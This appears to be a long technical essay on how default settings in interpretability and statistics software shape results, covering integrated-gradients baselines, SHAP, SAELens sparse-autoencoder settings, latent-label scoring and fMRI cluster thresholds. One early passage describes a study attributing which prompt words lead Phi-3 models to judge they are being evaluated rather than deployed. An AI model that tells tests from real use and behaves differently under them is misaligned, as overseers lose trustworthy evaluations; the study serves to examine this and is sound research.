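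This is the best support here for a zero default in text, but it comes from one model that scores texts, and models that generate text may behave differently. The test also removes words, which is another assumption about how to represent missing input. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a different path for integrated gradients, is stricter, stating that the baseline "is not a benign implementation detail".

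Some researchers use a zero baseline with generative models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for the words that lead two Phi-3 models to judge that a prompt comes from a test rather than real use. It applies integrated gradients to 300 generated prompts, with a zero-embedding baseline and 50 steps. The score it attributes to the words is the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment".

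That study places each prompt inside an instruction to classify it. The baseline appears to remove both the instruction and the prompt, and the analysis then discards the instruction's scores. The remaining scores no longer have to add up to the change in output, so completeness has to be checked before the instruction's scores are discarded. Keeping the instruction in the baseline would measure something narrower, the prompt's effect when the instruction is already present. In the earlier function x₁x₂, if x₁ is the instruction and x₂ the prompt, removing both gives the prompt a score of 3, and removing only the prompt gives it 6.

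Real text can also serve as the baseline. *XU-RS* (2026) explains a model's uncertainty about its answers to medical exam questions, using expected gradients with other training questions as baselines. The model can read each baseline as ordinary text, but the method compares prompts position by position, so halfway along the path every vector is a mixture of two words that may be unrelated. The scores explain why the model is more or less uncertain about this question than about typical exam questions, which is probably what a doctor would want to know. They don't explain its uncertainty relative to having no question.

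### Background data in SHAP

SHAP, a widely used attribution library, also requires a choice of baseline. It calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they are used to divide a reward among players. SHAP adds the features' values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the model's output. A feature's score is its average credit over all possible orders. Until a feature is added, SHAP uses a substitute value, usually taken from a table of examples called the background data.

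If the background is the single row (1, 1), the Shapley values for x₁x₂ at (2, 3) are 2 and 3, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods can also give different results. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values divide it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

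For models made of decision trees, SHAP's TreeExplainer has a setting called feature_perturbation with two main options. The "interventional" option fills in unknown features from the rows of a background dataset. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that this option ignores how features occur together in the data. The "tree_path_dependent" option needs no background dataset. When the tree splits on an unknown feature, this option follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples took each one.

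In a made-up example, a decision tree splits patients by whether they smoke, then splits only the smokers by whether they have high blood pressure. It predicts a risk of 10 for patients with both and 0 for everyone else. Of 100 training patients, 50 have neither, 10 only smoke and 40 have both. The table gives the expected risk for a patient with both, as the features become known. The interventional column uses all 100 patients as the background.

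| What is known | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| **Score for smoking** | **2.5** | **4.5** |
| **Score for blood pressure** | **3.5** | **1.5** |

Once a patient is known to smoke, the interventional option draws blood pressure from all 100 patients, 40% of whom have high blood pressure. The path-dependent option uses only the 50 smokers, 80% of whom have it. Whether blood pressure or smoking matters more therefore depends on the option, even with the same tree and patients. By default, TreeExplainer checks that the scores and the expected output add up to the prediction, and both sets of scores pass this check.

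Both options are reasonable. Interventional scores measure how the model's output changes when its inputs are changed, including to combinations that never occur, such as non-smokers with high blood pressure in this example. Path-dependent scores also reflect which features occur together in the training data. A user who passes a background table to get a more familiar reference group may not expect it to change the type of score as well.

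SHAP version 0.47.0, released on 5 March 2025, changed the documented default from "interventional" to "auto", which selects the interventional option if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. Older documentation for a community version of SHAP already gives path-dependent as the default without background data, so the new name mostly describes what the library did before. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list the change under "Other Changes" and not as a breaking change.

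By default, SHAP explains a model's raw output, which is the log-odds for a two-class XGBoost model and a probability for a scikit-learn random forest. A user who wants probabilities from XGBoost has to use the interventional option, which requires background data. Switching from log-odds to probabilities can therefore change how the library treats missing features, and the user may attribute the whole difference in the explanations to the new units.

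The size of the background matters too. SHAP's maintainers recommend 100 to 1,000 random rows, because the running time grows with the number of rows. The library sometimes uses only a sample of the table the user supplies. Since version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, SHAP logs a message when this happens, but many users still won't see it because Python's logging system normally hides messages at the INFO level. Users who want their scores to be reproducible should draw the sample themselves and save the rows with the results.

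## Sparse autoencoders: sparsity, architecture and training settings

Trying a second sparsity level means training another SAE, which takes hours on one high-end GPU according to SAELens, while trying a second baseline in integrated gradients takes a fraction of a second per text. Researchers therefore have more reason to leave an SAE's settings unchanged, and people who download the finished SAE can't change most of them.

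### Four ways to make an SAE sparse

An SAE turns an activation z into a list of latent values h, then uses them to rebuild z:

h = σ(W_enc(z − b_dec) + b_enc)

SAE(z) = W_dec h + b_dec

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc determines how strongly one latent responds to z, and each column of W_dec is that latent's direction in the dictionary. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned biases. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. Training minimises

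‖z − SAE(z)‖² + α · (sparsity penalty) + β · (penalty for latents that never activate)

In the classic design, the sparsity penalty is the sum of the latent values, known as the L1 penalty. Take a single latent whose direction has length 1, and an activation that is just a number z. If the latent has the value f, the loss is

(z − f)² + αf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(z − f) + α, which is zero at

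f = z − α/2

For z = 4, the best latent value is 1.5 with a penalty of α = 5 and 3.5 with α = 1. If z is below α/2, the best value is zero and the latent stays off. So α determines both how large an input must be to switch the latent on and how far an active latent falls below its input, which is called shrinkage.

Training could also lower the L1 penalty without making activations sparser, by shrinking them and lengthening the decoder directions. An activation of 2 on a direction of length 1 reconstructs the same vector as an activation of 1 on a direction of length 2, but its penalty is twice as large. Multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction makes both penalties 2. This supports the SAELens maintainers' view that the penalty should always be scaled this way.

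The other three designs use a cut-off. TopK keeps the k largest latent values for each token. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest values across a batch of b tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. The table shows all four designs applied to the same three latents on two tokens. The L1 row gives the values that training pushes toward if the three directions are at right angles.

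| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sparsity | 9, 8, 7 | 3, 1, 0.5 |
| L1, α = 5 | 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 9, 8, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 9, 8, 7 | 3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 5, 0.8 and 2 | 9, 8, 7 | 0, 1, 0 |

All four methods have an L0 of 2, but they don't all activate the same latents on the second token. A paper that reports its SAE's L0 but not the method therefore leaves out a choice that affects the findings.

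SAELens saves a trained BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, so that the SAE also works on a single token. Any threshold between 1 and 3 would reproduce the BatchTopK row in the table. With this fixed threshold, the average number of active latents on new text can differ from k.

JumpReLU needs a penalty of its own. The original version, from Google DeepMind, counts the active latents. A newer version from Anthropic replaces the count with a smooth curve:

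Σ_i tanh(c · h_i · ‖d_i‖)

Here d_i is the latent's direction, and c is 4 by default in SAELens. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is 0.38 at a value of 0.1 and 0.999 at a value of 1, and it is practically the same at a value of 4. Large values therefore undergo almost none of the shrinkage that L1 causes.

### SAELens' defaults from July 2025 to April 2026

The documentation for SAELens changed a good deal in the nine months after version 6 came out.

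| Setting | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | Default | Legacy |
| TopK SAE | Popular alternative | Legacy |
| BatchTopK SAE | More modern form of TopK | State of the art |
| JumpReLU SAE | State of the art | State of the art |
| k, if the user sets nothing | 100 | 100 |
| JumpReLU bandwidth in sample code | 0.05 | 0.01 for the original penalty, 2.0 for Anthropic's |
| JumpReLU starting threshold in sample code | 0.01 | 0.01 for the original penalty, 0.1 for Anthropic's |

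In July 2025, SAELens trained SAEs with an L1 penalty by default. By April 2026, its maintainers recommended BatchTopK or JumpReLU for better performance, although they still called L1 SAEs a good starting point for learning. The first sample training run on the same page as this recommendation still trained an L1 SAE, by then a legacy design. The warning came much further down the page, so a newcomer could copy the sample without seeing it.

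SAELens version 6 raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth and also raised the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. According to the SAELens migration guide, the larger bandwidth makes these SAEs "more responsive during training". A small change to a threshold usually leaves the set of active latents unchanged, so the ordinary gradient can't train the threshold. SAELens instead estimates a gradient from inputs near the threshold, and the bandwidth is the width of the range that counts as near.

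If a latent's values before the cut-off are spread evenly between −5 and 5, training adjusts the threshold using one value in 10,000 at the old default bandwidth of 0.001, one in 200 at the new default of 0.05, and one in five at Anthropic's 2.0. A wider bandwidth lets training use more values but makes the gradient estimate rougher, because values far from the threshold also influence it.

This helps explain why JumpReLU needs so much data. In July 2025, the maintainers advised training on at least 2 billion tokens, and ideally 4 billion, at the default bandwidth. The sample L1 run uses about 123 million, so a user who changed only its architecture to JumpReLU would train on about a sixteenth of the recommended minimum.

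*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic described the method in January 2025 without sample code or benchmarks, and that most people ignored it. SAELens later added support for it, and its maintainers now recommend matching Anthropic's settings. Their recommendation doesn't include the caveat that Anthropic's researchers gave in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where they offered the setup as a starting point and said that they "haven't extensively ablated all the decisions".

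Users also have to change several settings together. Anthropic's penalty requires a bandwidth of 2.0, 40 times the default introduced in version 6. Someone who switches to the new penalty without changing the bandwidth would train with a combination that neither Anthropic nor SAELens recommends. The maintainers' general warning about their defaults covers this case, but it doesn't help users notice the mismatch.

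### A copied penalty

The sparsity that an L1 penalty produces depends on the norm of the activations. If every activation doubles in norm, the cut-off stays at α/2, so more latents activate. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes this problem in an early SAE implementation, where L0 was correlated with the norm of the model's activations, so the same penalty produced different sparsity in different layers.

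SAELens has an option that removes most of this variation. With this option, an older version of the library multiplies all activations by one factor so that their average length is the square root of their number of dimensions. That is 27.7 for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions.

An instruction file called SAELens, which Orchestra Research wrote for AI coding agents, turns this option on and sets the L1 penalty to 0.00008. The official tutorial also turns it on but sets the penalty to 5, which is 62,500 times as large. Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, loads the file when a user who has installed it asks for this kind of work.

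The two samples train on different models and layers, which could justify different penalties, but hardly a difference this large. Both use version 6's StandardTrainingSAEConfig class, so the library should calculate both losses the same way. In the one-latent case, a penalty of 0.00008 lowers the latent's value by 0.00004. When activations have an average length of 27.7, a reduction this small puts almost no pressure on any latent to switch off.

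The comparison assumes that the library sums the squared error over dimensions rather than averaging it, which it almost certainly does. The tutorial's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so with averaging, its penalty of 5 would act like 5,120 in the one-latent formula. That would switch off every input below 2,560, and the average activation has a length of only 32, so the tutorial could not produce a working SAE.

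Someone probably updated the file's configuration format and kept the value 0.00008. A Chinese version of the file from Nous Research and a copy in skills.cat's *Sparse Autoencoder Training* both give this value in the format that SAELens used before version 6. At that time, SAELens also had an option to normalise the squared error, and 0.00008 may once have suited the normalised loss. The official tutorial from that period, SAELens' *Training SAEs*, already combined a penalty of 5 with normalisation switched off.

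An agent could catch the error, because the same instruction file gives a target L0 of 50 to 200 and lists checking L0 as a step. The sample run would probably produce an L0 far above that target. However, the file gives 0.00005 to 0.0001 as the typical range for the penalty, and even the top of that range is 50,000 times smaller than the tutorial's value. An agent that stayed within the range would keep missing the target.

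### What goes wrong when L0 is too low

Papers that introduce new SAE designs usually treat L0 as a trade-off, in which fewer active latents are easier to read and more give a better reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained at a different value learns the wrong directions.

They tested this on artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. Some features tended to occur together and others tended to exclude each other. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

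| L0 in training | Latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes several features |
| 11 | Each latent matches one feature |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

A smaller experiment used five features, with two active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from the correct dictionary and trained it further with an L0 of 1.8. When the first feature tended to occur with the other four, each of their latents gained a positive amount of it, and when it tended to be absent, they gained a negative amount. Without any correlation, the latents did not mix features. The researchers suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two topics rarely occur together.

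The reconstruction error causes this. Suppose 40% of inputs contain only feature A, 40% contain both A and B, and 20% contain neither. Each feature has strength 1, the two directions are at right angles, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time.

| Direction of the latent | Error on A alone | Error on A and B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A and B in the ratio 6 to 4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

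The mixed latent does slightly worse on the first kind of input and much better on the second, so training leads to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for a simplified SAE without biases. Whenever some inputs have more active features than k allows, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there will move away.

This also undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0. In the 50-feature experiment, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5. The correct dictionary, restricted to five active latents on average, had an error of 4.88, so a researcher relying on the plot would have rejected it.

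Setting L0 too high does less harm than setting it too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. They think the mixed latents are a local minimum that is hard to leave during training, and that no similar pressure exists when L0 is too high.

### Evidence from language models

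Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to rely on indirect measures. One is sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents can predict labels in more than 100 classification tasks. The other uses only the dictionary:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs of latents

If two latents each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. Widespread mixing therefore raises the average cosine similarity. In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0.

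They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, using 500 million tokens for each. In both models, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at around the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated that the correct L0 is 200 to 250.

The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that very low values are harmful, but weaker evidence for any exact number. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum of c_dec fell somewhere in a wide, nearly flat range above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. They also examined only a few layers and assumed that every feature is a single direction.

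A BatchTopK SAE may not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, since BatchTopK uses one threshold for all of them. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0.

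JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's method reached an L0 close to the correct 11 on the artificial data across a wide range of penalties. This is some independent support for a setup that Anthropic had not tested extensively, and it suggests that the exact penalty matters less in this design than k does in BatchTopK.

### Is 100 a reasonable default for k?

SAELens sets k to 100 by default for every model, layer and dictionary width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that this is about half the correct value for the layers they studied. Setting k to 5 instead of 11 on the artificial data, a similar shortfall, damaged every latent. A shortfall of this proportion may not have the same effect in language models, but setting k too low seems to do more harm than setting it too high.

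Chanin co-authored SAELens, and the default was still 100 in April 2026, eight months after the paper appeared. There are arguments for keeping it. Someone reading the active latents on each token has half as many to read at 100 as at 200, and 200 may be far too many for a small model. The library's developers also can't know in advance which model its users will study.

These arguments support making k a required parameter more than they support keeping the default of 100. If SAELens has to supply a number, the experiments suggest that a value that is probably too high is better than one that is probably too low. Starting with a high k and lowering it during training would be safer still, judging by the run that went from 20 to 11.

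The best L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the data with 50 features. The best L0 was then about 7.6, because the narrow SAE mostly learned the 25 most frequent features, and 7.6 of those were active on average. A user who keeps k fixed while trying several widths therefore changes both the number of features the SAE can represent and the distance between k and its best value.

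Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents contained parts of the features that the SAE was too narrow to represent, so choosing L0 well can't fully make up for a dictionary that is too small. Narrow dictionaries are also a problem in Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries of increasing width, so SAELens' maintainers warn against making the innermost one very narrow.

Researchers who load a published SAE instead of training one face the same problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up the SAEs available both in SAELens and on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that most of those with a reported L0 had an L0 below 100. If they are right, many of the latents people have studied and named are mixtures. They suspect that this also explains some of the disappointing results of steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to the model's activations to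 change its output.

Orchestra Research's instruction file recommends more sparsity when latents are hard to interpret, and suggests a TopK SAE with k = 50. More sparsity will help if L0 is too high, but if L0 is already too low, the latents are hard to interpret because they mix features, and a smaller k would mix them further.

A researcher can find out which case applies by training SAEs at several values of k and comparing their c_dec. Computing c_dec takes a few lines of code and no labelled data, but the comparison requires extra training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the best L0 automatically during a single run. Their method worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

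### Random seeds, training text and context length

An SAE's initial weights are random, and the seed that generates them is another setting. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one reason to doubt how much SAEs reveal. A researcher who reports that a model has a certain feature because one latent responds to it should therefore look for that latent in an SAE trained with another seed.

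Other settings affect how much the seed matters. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The penalty increased the share of features that appeared with all three seeds and roughly doubled the success rate of steering. So some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the training method, not the language model.

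The choice of training text probably matters too. The feature mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe depends on correlations in the training data, so an SAE trained on medical articles could mix features that rarely occur together elsewhere. They trained SAEs on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a general text collection, and the best L0 might differ for another collection. SAELens' sample run uses a dataset of simple stories, which suits the tiny model in the example but would be a poor choice for most other models.

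SAELens' maintainers give no measurements to support their preference for longer passages. The passages in Orchestra Research's file have 128 tokens, half as many as in the shorter of SAELens' two samples. SAELens also lists pre-tokenized datasets with passages of 128 to 8,192 tokens, so a user who picks one to save time may choose a passage length without thinking about it.

The length of training passages probably affects which latents an SAE learns. If every passage has 128 tokens, the SAE never receives an activation that depends on a word 500 tokens earlier, so it can't learn a latent for that connection. A researcher who later runs it on long documents could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't make such connections.

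The sample runs use 32-bit numbers. SAELens' maintainers report that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory, but don't know why. They advise users who change the format to compare the quality of the resulting SAEs.

### Scoring the labels of latents

Many papers use automatic labels to compare the quality of SAEs. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description, such as "names of European cities". A second language model then scores the description. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether these scores depend more on the SAE or on how the researcher produces them.

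The evaluation used four common scores. Simulation measures how well a model can predict the latent's value on each token from the label alone. Detection tests whether a model can distinguish passages that activate the latent from those that don't. Fuzzing has a model judge whether marked tokens fit the label. Purity measures whether the strongest activations all belong to the labelled concept.

One study of SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the label, and the wording of the label. Separately, it compared three SAE designs, L1, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. On both models, the four changes in procedure together explained more of the variation in every score than the SAE design did.

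On Pythia-160M, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the SAE design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the choice of text collection accounted for 50%.

Four sources added together have an obvious advantage over one, but here just one of the four outweighed the design. A more serious limitation is that van der Ben and colleagues compared only three designs, at one layer of each model, and used only one model for scoring. The results show that a small difference in label scores between two papers is weak evidence that one design is better, but they don't show that all SAE designs are equally good.

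The scores of single latents were even less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

If the variance between latents is 0.03 and the variance in each latent's score across procedures is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. A value near zero means a latent's score under one procedure does not predict its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table gives the results for Apertus-8B.

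| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of example passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly affects three of the four scores, so those three respond to its meaning. Drawing different passages from the same text collection changes almost all the results. Low consistency across collections is easier to justify, because a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That justification applies less to the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, yet the ten latents with the best simulation scores on each overlapped less than chance would predict.

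Averages over many latents hide this instability. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Researchers can therefore trust an average more than a list of the best-labelled latents, but they need the list to pick latents for steering or for a circuit. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with fresh draws of passages, since this check needs the fewest resources and often reveals the most instability.

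The weight penalty made TopK SAEs more consistent between seeds and about twice as successful at steering, but it left their average label score essentially unchanged. A developer who chose default settings by that score alone would have seen no reason to include the penalty.

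## Defaults as stored knowledge, and how to make them visible

When developers test a setting and make the best value the default, everyone who installs the library benefits, including people who never hear about the test. The philosopher Davis Baird describes something similar in laboratory equipment. According to Clark University's summary of his 2004 book *Thing Knowledge*, instruments are themselves a form of scientific knowledge, not only tools for supporting theories. Borck's (2005) review, *Davis Baird*, names three of the book's examples: Watson and Crick's model of DNA, Faraday's primitive electric motor of 1821 and a spectrometer for chemical analysis.

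### A spectrometer in a foundry

A spectrometer separates the light from a glowing sample into lines of different wavelengths. Each element produces its own set of lines, and their brightness shows how much of the element is present. Before the mid-1940s, analysts recorded the lines on photographic film and determined the concentrations from the film, which took skill and hours of work.

Baird (1998), in *Encapsulating Knowledge*, tells how Dow Chemical replaced this procedure. In 1943, Dow was making magnesium alloy for aircraft, and the alloy needed a precise amount of calcium. Too little calcium kept the metal from rolling properly, and too much made it burn when welded. Testing with film was too slow to finish before the molten metal was poured, so Dow often discovered a bad batch only after pouring, and had to scrap it.

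Jason Saunderson and two colleagues replaced the film with photomultiplier tubes, which turn light into electric charge, and added electronics that displayed the concentrations directly. They began in January 1944 and had a working instrument by September. Within a month of its installation in the foundry basement, it was analysing 4,000 samples a month.

The team had to solve two problems that later operators never needed to know about. The best condensers on the market did not hold the charge from the tubes well enough, so the team developed a new kind using polystyrene. The tubes also gave very different readings depending on where the light landed, so the team used a plate of ground quartz to spread the light. Baird describes such instruments as "de-skilling" their operators, because the skill is now in the machine.

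Baird argues that instruments belong in what Karl Popper called objective knowledge, which includes the theories in library books whether or not anyone is thinking about them. Many philosophers would object that only people know things, since knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief and a spectrometer has no beliefs. Baird rejects that definition. A spectrometer doesn't describe anything, so it can't be true or false, and he judges it by whether it performs its function.

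This answers only part of the objection. Unlike a book, which can explain why a theory is right, the dial shows only a concentration, so an operator can learn how much calcium is in the metal without learning why the reading is reliable. For software, what the user receives matters more than what counts as knowing. A default carries knowledge in a useful sense if people who accept it get the setting a well-informed expert would have chosen for their case.

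In *Science in Action* (1987), the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour used the engineers' term "black box" for a machine or a fact that people rely on without looking inside. When it works well, they have less reason to open it, and they forget the choices its makers once argued over. Baird uses the same term more approvingly, for the hard work of making a physical effect dependable. The quartz plate fits both descriptions, since it made the readings stable and nobody in the foundry had to ask about it.

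### How a default differs from an instrument

Users can read a software default, such as Captum's n_steps=50, in the documentation, whereas an operator would have had to open the spectrometer to find the quartz plate. But users can't tell from the number alone why the developers chose it or when it stops being suitable.

A software release can change a default for everyone who updates and has never set it, whereas a spectrometer stays the same until someone works on it. SAELens version 6 changed the default JumpReLU bandwidth in this way.

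Errors in a default are also harder to notice. If Saunderson's instrument had measured calcium wrongly, Dow would have found out when the metal burned or failed to roll. A researcher who uses an unsuitable baseline in integrated gradients gets no such warning, because there is usually no independent measurement of which words mattered. Baird's standard of whether a device performs its function works best where failure is visible, and with many interpretability methods it isn't.

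Saunderson's team also built their instrument for one alloy at one company. A library's developers can't know which models, prompts or data their users will bring, so a default that works well in the case they tested may be wrong in another.

### Shared choices and shared errors

The case for defaults is strongest for beginners. Someone who has never trained an SAE has no basis for choosing a learning rate, a dictionary width and a sparsity level, and would probably give up if SAELens required all three. Defaults also make results easier to compare.

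They can limit wishful choices as well. Suppose an analyst tries five settings, each with a 5% chance of producing a false finding, and reports whichever one gives a result. If the five are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

An analyst who always keeps the default has a 5% chance. This benefit depends on analysts keeping the default, since it doesn't stop them from trying the alternatives.

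The main argument against defaults is that they make errors go together. Take 20 studies, each with a 10% chance of using a wrong setting. On average, 2 of them are wrong, whether the researchers choose separately or all use one default. The variance of the number of wrong studies is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

Here n is the number of studies, p is the chance of an error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two studies. ρ is 0 when the studies choose their settings separately and 1 when they all use a single shared default.

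| | Separate choices | One shared default |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong studies | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 6 |
| Chance that none is wrong | 12% | 90% |
| Chance that at least half are wrong | Less than 0.001% | 10% |

When 20 studies choose their settings separately, a few are probably wrong, but the others will contradict them. If they all use the same default, most likely all 20 are right, but there is a 10% chance that all are wrong and agree with each other. In that case, a reader who counts 20 matching results as strong evidence would be badly misled. Partial sharing also has a large effect, since the standard deviation of the number of wrong studies is already 3.2 at ρ = 0.25.

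The comparison understates the benefit of defaults, because developers often choose better settings than their users do. If the default has only a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies falls from 2 to 0.4, but there is a 2% chance that every study has the same error. A shared error is also easier to correct once someone finds it, provided each study reported its settings, because the same correction applies to all of them.

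A widely used default needs more testing than any single researcher's choice. Brain imaging researchers learned this after their field's most common methods had been used for more than twenty years without a proper test.

### Cluster thresholds in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen to find which parts of the brain are active. The software divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and computes a test statistic for each. Many researchers then look for clusters of neighbouring active voxels. They keep every voxel whose p-value is below a cut-off, called the cluster-defining threshold, and check whether any remaining group is larger than chance would produce. When there is no real effect, the procedure is meant to report at least one false cluster in only 5% of analyses.

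Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this promise for the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They ran 3 million group analyses on scans of 499 healthy people at rest, as if these people had been performing a task. Some analyses compared two groups drawn at random, so the groups didn't differ systematically and every significant cluster was a false positive.

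*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the work, used data from 396 people and lists the packages' defaults. SPM's cluster-defining threshold was .001, FSL's was .01, and AFNI had none. The packages also smoothed the images, which blurs neighbouring voxels together, by 8, 5 and 4 millimetres respectively. Two people who both "used the default settings" of different packages could therefore have run quite different analyses.

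With a threshold of .01, up to 60% of analyses produced a false cluster in the 2015 version and up to 70% in the published paper. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, objected that 70% was the worst result from more than 3,000 combinations. Cox and his co-authors maintain AFNI, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they used Eklund and colleagues' data. For most of the standard methods, the rate was 15–40% at .01 and 5–15% at .001. FSL's default of .01 therefore typically gave three to eight times the nominal error rate, and SPM's default of .001 gave one to three times.

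These rates are the chance of at least one false cluster in an analysis with no real effect. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explains that a 70% chance of a false positive doesn't mean that 70% of reported findings are false.

The packages went wrong because of an assumption about noise. They assumed that the correlation between the noise in two voxels falls with their distance r along a bell curve:

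f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

In real scans the correlation first falls quickly, then much more slowly. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture of two curves fits it well:

h(r) = a exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) exp(−r / c)

With made-up values of a = 0.6, b = 3 mm and c = 10 mm, the correlation at a distance of 12 mm is 0.12 under the mixture and 0.0003 under the bell curve. Noise therefore forms larger clusters than the packages allowed for. The error was worse at .01 because a looser threshold lets through more voxels and so produces larger clusters. Eklund and colleagues name a second cause, the assumption that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain.

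Permutation tests don't need these assumptions. They shuffle the group labels thousands of times and compare the real clusters with those from the shuffled data. In the 2015 experiments, they kept the error rate near 5% when comparing two groups, but not always when testing a single group.

### How the default thresholds affected published studies

FSL's threshold of .01 had some early support. YNiC, the neuroimaging centre at York, forwarded its FSL users an email citing a 1999 paper that gave .01 as a practical limit for accurate results. According to the email, work from 2003 and 2010 found even this level unstable and recommended .001. In 2014, *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* also proposed .001 as the default limit. FSL's default was still .01 when Eklund and colleagues tested it.

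Nichols, one of the authors, posted numbers showing how closely researchers followed the defaults. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, he sorts 480 published studies by package and threshold. The studies come from a review of papers published in 2010 and 2011, and the table covers the three packages that Eklund and colleagues tested.

| Package | Default threshold in 2015 | Studies | Used .01 or looser | Used .001 or stricter |
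|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSL | .01 | 68 | 78% | 21% |
| AFNI | None | 57 | 32% | 26% |
| SPM | .001 | 298 | 9% | 74% |

Of the 68 FSL studies, 44 used exactly .01, and 206 of the 298 SPM studies used exactly .001. Researchers may have had other reasons for these choices, such as laboratory habits, but the difference between the two groups is so large that the defaults very probably caused much of it.

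AFNI had no default threshold, so its users had to choose their own. As a group, they used stricter thresholds than FSL's users but looser ones than SPM's users. In this case, having no default was better for researchers than having a bad one, but worse than having a good one.

Instead of software defaults, some researchers used a rule of thumb that kept only clusters of at least ten voxels. Cox and colleagues trace it to a paper whose simulations covered one group of 32 people, with voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm. Later studies kept the ten-voxel minimum with voxels of other sizes. Ten voxels of 2 × 2 × 2 mm total 80 mm³, the volume of only 1.3 of the original voxels. When Eklund and colleagues used that volume as the minimum, with a threshold of .001, most methods found at least one false cluster in 50–90% of analyses. As with the fixed noise level in pyvene's tutorial, people copied a number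 without the conditions that had made it suitable.

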